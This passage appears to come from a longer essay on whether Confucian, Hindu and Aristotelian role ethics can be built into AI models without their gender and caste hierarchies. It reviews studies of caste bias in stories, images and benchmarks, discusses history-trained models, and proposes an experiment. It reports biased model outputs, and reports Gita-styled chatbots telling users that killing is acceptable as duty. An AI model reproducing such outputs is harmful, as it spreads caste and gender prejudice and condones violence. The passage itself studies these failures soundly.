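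On existence across generations, Hou and Green quote a sentence from the *Politics* about people who cannot exist without each other, namely male and female, and end the quotation with an ellipsis. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, the sentence continues with a second such pair, "natural ruler and subject", and Aristotle then says that the subject is by nature a slave. The omission does not weaken their argument, which does not rest on Aristotle's authority. But readers who saw the missing words would have been warned that he introduced natural slavery as necessary for survival. The survival argument does not exclude slavery either, since slave societies have lasted for centuries. Hou and Green bring in equality separately, by listing the United Nations goals of gender equality and reduced inequalities under "society".

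An AI assistant that carries out other people's orders may have more in common with Aristotle's slave than with his citizen. Aristotle thought slaves and citizens had different virtues, so a developer who wants to give an assistant his virtues has to specify which of the two sets they mean.

### Are thin principles safer?

A developer could avoid these problems by leaving traditions alone and asking only that a model be helpful, honest and harmless, since none of these words ranks one group above another. Varshney objects that such values are too general and can hide bad behaviour: "Helpful to whom? Harmless to whom? Honest in what way?" Hou and Green make a similar complaint. Suppose a father asks for a message that will persuade his daughter to resign from her job and come home. A model that only helps its user will write a persuasive one. To respond differently, for instance by including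 a question about the daughter's wishes, it needs a standard for what a father may demand, and the word "helpful" does not provide one. The model will still have picked up such a standard from its training text or its raters, but nobody will have written it down for others to criticise.

Varshney is right about this, but that doesn't make general principles colonial. One of his examples is an early Anthropic instruction telling a model not to prefer answers that show racism or sexism. A Dalit or a woman has more to fear from a model without that instruction than from an American company having written it. Varshney also objects that an early constitution for Claude, Anthropic's model, used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Yet an Indian delegate, Hansa Mehta, persuaded the drafters to write that "all human beings", not "all men", are born free and equal. She evidently knew that courts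 had read general words as excluding women.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 relies more on explaining values than on listing rules. Anthropic wants Claude's ethics to stay grounded in values that deep strands of the human ethical tradition would recognise and endorse, and to reflect those strands' capacity to grow and do better by their own lights. Where the strands disagree, the constitution favours those that emphasise cooperation and fair terms for people who differ deeply. This approach is close to Walzer's and MacIntyre's view that traditions can improve by their own standards, and it gives a model a reason to prefer Ban Zhao or Basava to the *Record of Rites* or Manu. It is also open to Okin's objection to Walzer, because people in a tradition may see nothing to improve if its subordinate members have learned to accept their place. Fair terms might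 exclude a hierarchy or compromise with it, depending on whether the people at the bottom help decide what is fair.

Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should respond to most moral questions by describing the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a side, but it should say clearly that violations of human rights are wrong. This exception covers slavery, but it is much less clear that it covers a family that expects a daughter to give up her job.

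### "Honour the duties of a person's role"

Suppose a developer gives a model this instruction, which a Confucian or a Hindu could equally have written. A 30-year-old nurse tells the model that her father has had a stroke and that her parents want her to resign and move home to look after him. Her brother lives nearby, but nobody has asked him to resign. She asks what she should do. No one has tested this, so the answers below are only what each version of the instruction seems to support.

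The raw instruction does not define a daughter's duties, so the model has to take a definition from elsewhere. If it relies on the older texts, it will conclude that a daughter obeys her father and works inside the household, and it may offer to draft her resignation letter. *PICACO*'s four values also favor going home, since doing so would be kind to her family, meet its expectations, follow custom and keep her father safe. The model can reach this answer without suggesting that women are inferior.

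The developer might then delete everything in the model's instructions and source texts about women obeying men or staying at home. Its advice to sons and daughters alike would now be that children should care for a sick parent. This is an improvement, but the brother has not asked for advice, because his family never told him to give anything up. The model's answer therefore covers only the daughter's duty and advises her to go home, perhaps after checking whether she can take unpaid leave. Deletion leaves the same kind of gap here as it left in Kant's rule about voting.

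To remodel the instruction with Kleingeld's four steps, the developer would have to notice that it assumes someone has already divided up the work, and then say how to divide it. The new version might read:

- Take the duties of a role seriously, including what parents and other people with authority owe in return.
- Do not let sex or birth decide who does the work, and ask who else shares the duty.
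- Count what the duty would cost the person, including her income and her ability to leave later.
- Allow people to question a role or refuse a demand without treating them as having failed in it.

Under this version, the model would tell the nurse that her father's need gives her a duty to help make sure he is looked after, but not a duty to do all of it herself. It would ask what her brother could do, what her father wants, and whether her wages could pay for some of the care. It would say she can keep her job and still be a good daughter. If she decided to resign anyway, it should help her plan the move and not treat her as a victim.

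Her parents could complain that this replaces the role of daughter instead of honouring it, and they would be partly right. The second rule rests on the premise that women and men have an equal claim to direct their own lives, which *shu* alone did not supply. Varshney might add that a company has no business imposing that premise on their community. But the nurse belongs to the community too, and the raw instruction would impose her parents' view on her. The remodelled version also keeps the tradition's recognition of her father's claim on her, which a model told only to respect her choices would have no reason to mention.

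Even good advice from the model may not change the outcome, because it cannot raise a nurse's pay. If her brother earns twice as much and the family cannot afford a carer, the four rules may still lead them to decide that she should resign. The model can add that many families face the same calculation and that daughters usually lose by it.

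## Do AI models take up a tradition's hierarchy along with its principles?

The answers to the nurse were guesses about how a model would interpret an instruction. So far, researchers have instead mostly measured whether models reproduce caste when their instructions mention no ethical tradition.

### Caste in stories and pictures

*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compared the castes in stories written by GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI introduced in late 2023, with the census. The model wrote 7,200 short stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Half of the prompts asked it to mention the main characters' caste where relevant. Each prompt came in three versions. One asked for a story without showing the model its earlier ones, while the other two listed the stories it had already written and asked for "another" or "a different"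 one.

When the prompt simply asked for a story, the General castes, the official category that includes the upper castes, appeared far more often than their share of the population would predict. In stories about deaths, they were overrepresented by between 23 percentage points, in Tamil Nadu, and 57, in Uttar Pradesh. Asking for variety had uneven effects. Birth stories set in Rajasthan came close to the state's population when the prompt asked for a different story, but in Uttar Pradesh the General castes could still be 43 points above their share. Elsewhere the model sometimes overcorrected and made them too rare. Hindus remained overrepresented in three of the four states whatever the prompt.

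The weddings had a surprising result. Most Indian families marry within their caste, and the researchers expected the model to leave out couples who do not. Instead, it wrote about far more of them than there really are. One possible explanation is that it picks the caste of the bride and the groom separately. If three groups make up shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ of the population, separate choices produce mixed couples at this rate:

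*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₃(1 − *p*₃)

With shares of 20, 50 and 30 percent, for example, 62 percent of weddings would be mixed. The stories roughly fitted the formula.

GPT-4 Turbo gave high-caste people too many of the leading parts in its stories, but it had them marry people of any caste, often in plots about families who learn to accept the match. Marriage within the group keeps castes apart, so a model that had learned caste as a rule of conduct should have written few weddings between castes. It had apparently learned which castes are prominent without learning the prohibition. Seth and colleagues suspect that models exaggerate any advantage a group has in the training text, but they did not know what that text contained.

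Generated images give a fuller sense of caste as a way of life. Singh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Categories of Caste*, generated 1,536 images with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. They chose sixteen names, some typical of upper castes, some of lower castes, and others with an ambiguous surname or none. They requested images of each person alone and of every pair, in everyday situations such as eating, studying and praying. When asked to show people in their locality, the model put a smiling woman with an upper-caste name in a clean street and a man with a lower-caste name in a dirty one, holding a broom. Another image of the same man cleaning included a banner identifying the place as the colony of a low-ranked caste.

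Caste has traditionally assigned tasks such as sweeping and leading prayers by birth, so these images resemble the old order more than the stories do. But Singh and colleagues interpret selected images and report no rates, and few images could count against their interpretation. They saw signs that Gemini was ranking people by their usefulness both when it showed someone without a surname at work and when it showed someone else without a surname doing nothing. To find out how strong the pattern is, someone would have to generate many images for each prompt and count who is shown sweeping.

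### When a right answer counts as bias

*AMBEDKAR* (Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues, 2025) used 17,000 prompts built from Indian news reports that mentioned any of 136 castes, with the name of the caste hidden. A model had to rewrite each passage and fill in the missing name, and its bias score was the share of names it got right. In one example, a community in Uttar Pradesh protests against the withdrawal of job quotas. The correct answer is "Dalit", and the score counts that answer as bias.

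A well-informed, unprejudiced reader would also score badly on this test. Large models such as GPT-4o (2024) may have shown more "bias" than small ones because they contain more information about Indian politics. The test measures how closely a model associates a caste with certain events, but it can't show that the model approves of the association.

The paper also proposes a remedy, named after Ambedkar, who chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution. A small model generates several possible next words. A larger model, trained on 10,000 questions and answers about the constitution's articles on equality, then calculates each word's probability in the original passage and in a copy with the opposite slant, where "peaceful" might replace "violent". The system picks the word whose probability changes least between the two versions. The average score for caste fell from 0.54 to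 0.15.

In one of the examples, the prompt is a sentence in which a candidate of some unnamed caste feels discriminated against in an election. Without the remedy, the model makes the speaker a Dalit who faces discrimination. With it, the speaker becomes a teacher who recognises that personal identity can affect public engagement "in various ways". The remedy has removed the complaint of discrimination along with the caste. Mills objected to "colour-blind" uses of Kant's principle for much the same reason.

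In *FairI Tales*, Nawale, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions that knowledge could not help them answer. They wrote 20,000 scenarios into which they could insert any of 85 castes, religions, regions and tribes, and used them to test 14 models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and several versions of Llama 3. In one task, a model read two versions of an incident that differed only in the person's group, and had to say which was more plausible. When the incident was a crime, the version with a Dalit was judged more plausible in nearly 70 percent of its comparisons with other castes, and the version with a Brahmin in fewer than 35 percent.

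The right response was to refuse to choose, but most of the models seldom did so in this task. They refused more often when the researchers added "none of the above" as an option, so forcing a choice accounts for some of the effect. The task is still much better evidence of prejudice than the news test, because nothing in the incident pointed to either group. Users can also force a choice, as when an employer asks a model which of two workers probably took the money.

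The language of the prompt may make little difference. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (Bhatnagar, 2026) reports that six open models, including GPT-2 and a version of Gemma, had an average stereotype score of 1.40 in English and between 1.30 and 1.46 in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and a mixture of Hindi and English. These averages combine caste with religion, region and other categories. The scoring also ignores cases where a model prefers the opposite of the stereotype, so even a model with no overall leaning would score above zero.

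Developers have since released newer models than the ones in these tests, and those may behave differently.

### Names, news and dharma

None of this shows that dharma is entangled with caste. The prompts did not ask any model to follow dharma, and a model could have learned all these patterns from other sources. Newspapers report crimes and sometimes name the caste of the accused. Lists of names and occupations connect surnames with trades. Novels and films may contain more rich families than poor ones. A model trained without any Hindu scripture might still depict a man as a sweeper because of his surname.

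One detail in Nawale and colleagues' results supports this explanation. Across their models, Dalits did worse in good situations than in bad ones, but Buddhists did better. A Pew Research Center survey found that most Indian Buddhists belong to a Scheduled Caste, so a model that had learned a ranking by birth should have placed Buddhists low among the religions. The models were probably reacting to the kind of text each word appears in, since "Buddhist" often comes up in writing about meditation and "Dalit" in reports of poverty and violence.

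This doesn't help defenders of the separability claim either. A model might show no caste bias in these tests because its developer trained it not to, which wouldn't show whether the duties of one's station can survive without caste.

### Models that have read only old books

One way to get closer to the tradition itself is to train a model only on text written before the tradition's modern followers reformed it. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* explains why this attracts historians. Someone who studies the Munich Agreement of 1938 cannot forget the war that followed, and an ordinary language model has been trained on accounts of it. A model whose training text ends at a given date could preserve the norms of the society that wrote the text.

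*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of the antisemitic press. The larger one imitated a demographic report and invented contradictory figures for the number of Jews in the province. Given only "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice. Because the first prompt named the topic, the result shows that a user can bring out the prejudice, but not that it affects everything the model writes.

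For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, TypewriterLM, on English text from 1700 to 1913. Models are usually taught to answer questions using sample answers from present-day people or models, but these would bring back modern language and opinions. They therefore built the sample answers from the words of old documents. They also point out that another model, talkie, correctly named the American president of 1936, although its training text was supposed to stop at 1930.

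Modern morals could enter a model in the same way, and they would be harder to detect than a president's name. If a model meant to represent 1913 condemns slavery, it may have learned this from an abolitionist or from a modern grader. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the model's release page, says the conversational version was trained on old etiquette manuals and encyclopedias, but its makers also used another language model to judge its answers. They offer a second model with the same design, trained on modern text with the same amount of computation, so researchers can compare the two.

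*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 240 people talked to either talkie or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then predicted whether that model would call various contested situations good, bad or neither. Those who talked to talkie became less inclined to believe that the past was more moral than the present. This finding concerns the participants' views, and Yakura and colleagues stress that talking to such a model does not establish what people at the time believed.

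The entanglement claim is also hard to test with a model trained on a period's books, because those books do not make up a single tradition. Nearly 98 percent of TypewriterLM's training text comes from digitised books in Harvard Library's collections, and a collection of that size and date will include attacks on slavery and the subjection of women as well as defences of both. If the model produced advice that a wife should obey her husband, nobody could tell whether it came from Aristotle, Paul or a novel.

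*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, 2025) suggests a better method for a similar question. To learn how a group of writers affected opinions about marriage, researchers could further train one copy of a model on text that includes their works and another on text that omits them, then compare the copies. The same could be done with Aristotle's *Politics*. Underwood also warns that a modern model that merely imitates the past may import present-day norms, so a model told to reason as Aristotle did might give more humane answers than he would have.

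History-trained models could also help with the question of whether *junzi* excludes women, since few surviving texts describe women in the relevant way. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model of classical Chinese with a knowledge cutoff, intended for research on historical language. Researchers could give such a model pairs of short biographies, identical except that one is about a man and the other about a woman, and measure the probability it assigns to *junzi*, and separately to *ren*, as the next word of praise. A gap for both words might only mean that writers seldom praised women. A much larger gap for *junzi* would suggest that something about this word kept people from applying it to women, but that could equally be its meaning or an unstated restriction on its use.

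### Chatbots that speak as Krishna

In 2023 the news site Rest of World tried several chatbots that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions in the manner of the *Bhagavad Gita*. It reported that three of them gave answers describing killing someone as acceptable if it was one's duty.

Krishna does tell Arjuna something like this, but he is talking to a Kshatriya about a battle, and in the *Gita* the duty to fight belongs to that varna. A chatbot that gives the same advice to anyone who asks drops the restriction to that varna but keeps the exception to non-injury. Removing the hierarchy in this way makes the ethic worse. Reformers of dharma usually worry about the duties that a hierarchy imposes on people at the bottom, but they also need to check whether it limited a dangerous permission to a few people at the top.

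These answers do not show how much the *Gita* contributed, because GPT-3 might have said something similar without it. Testing this would require asking the same model the same questions with and without the scripture.

### An experiment that would test the claim

None of these studies gave a model a tradition's principle both with its hierarchy and without it. For the Confucian principle about roles, a researcher could give one model four different instructions:

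- **Original:** honour the duties of a person's role, with passages from the *Record of Rites* that say what daughters and wives must do.
- **Trimmed:** the same text without any statement that places women below men.
- **Remodelled:** the trimmed text with added rules about sharing the work, counting its cost and allowing people to refuse.
- **Control:** help the person decide what to do, with no mention of a tradition or of roles.

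The model would then advise people in situations where the duty conflicts with equal status, such as the nurse's. Each situation would come in two versions that differ only in whether the person is a daughter or a son. The main result for each instruction would be

gap = share of daughters told to give way − share of sons told to give way

The control is essential because a model may already treat daughters and sons differently when nobody mentions Confucius. Only the difference that a Confucian instruction adds to this existing gap can be due to the tradition. The caste studies measured something like the existing gap.

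The researcher also needs cases that don't involve equality, such as whether to spend a holiday with a lonely father or with friends. If the model gives the same advice in these cases under the trimmed instruction as under the control, the trimming may have closed the gap only by removing the principle entirely.

| Gap under the trimmed instruction | Advice in the other cases | What it suggests |
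|---|---|---|
| Close to the control | Still differs from the control | The principle works without the ranking |
| Close to the original | Still differs from the control | The ranking remains in the principle or in the words used for it |
| Close to the control | Same as the control | Trimming has emptied the principle |

The researcher could separate the last two possibilities in the second row by repeating the test with the tradition's name removed and its key terms replaced by invented words with the same definitions. If the gap then disappears, the old words were evoking the ranking, as Ambedkar said the names of the varnas did. If the gap persists, the content of the principle is the more likely cause.

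Matched pairs would miss one important failure. A model given a trimmed instruction might give sons and daughters the same advice, and so show no gap, even though only the daughter ever asks. Some of the questions should therefore come from the parents, who describe a son and a daughter with similar jobs and ask how to arrange the father's care. A model that passes the matched-pair test could still assign most of the work to the daughter.

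The test for dharma would have the same form. A sweeper's son and a priest's son might each ask whether to leave his father's occupation, under versions of the principle "do the duty of your station". Nawale and colleagues found strong caste stereotypes in older models, so the control gap could be large here.

The experiment would not be expensive, but it would need many different situations, because a model tends to repeat its answer when given the same one. A researcher needs roughly 400 independent answers for each instruction to reliably detect a difference between 50 and 60 percent. The raters who judge whether an answer tells someone to give way should not know which instruction produced it, and some should come from families that expect daughters to give way.

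Even a large gap under the trimmed instruction would not prove that the principle is entangled with the hierarchy. The model may have drawn a conclusion the principle doesn't support, as many human readers have. A defender of the tradition could point this out, but a developer would still have to rewrite the instruction.
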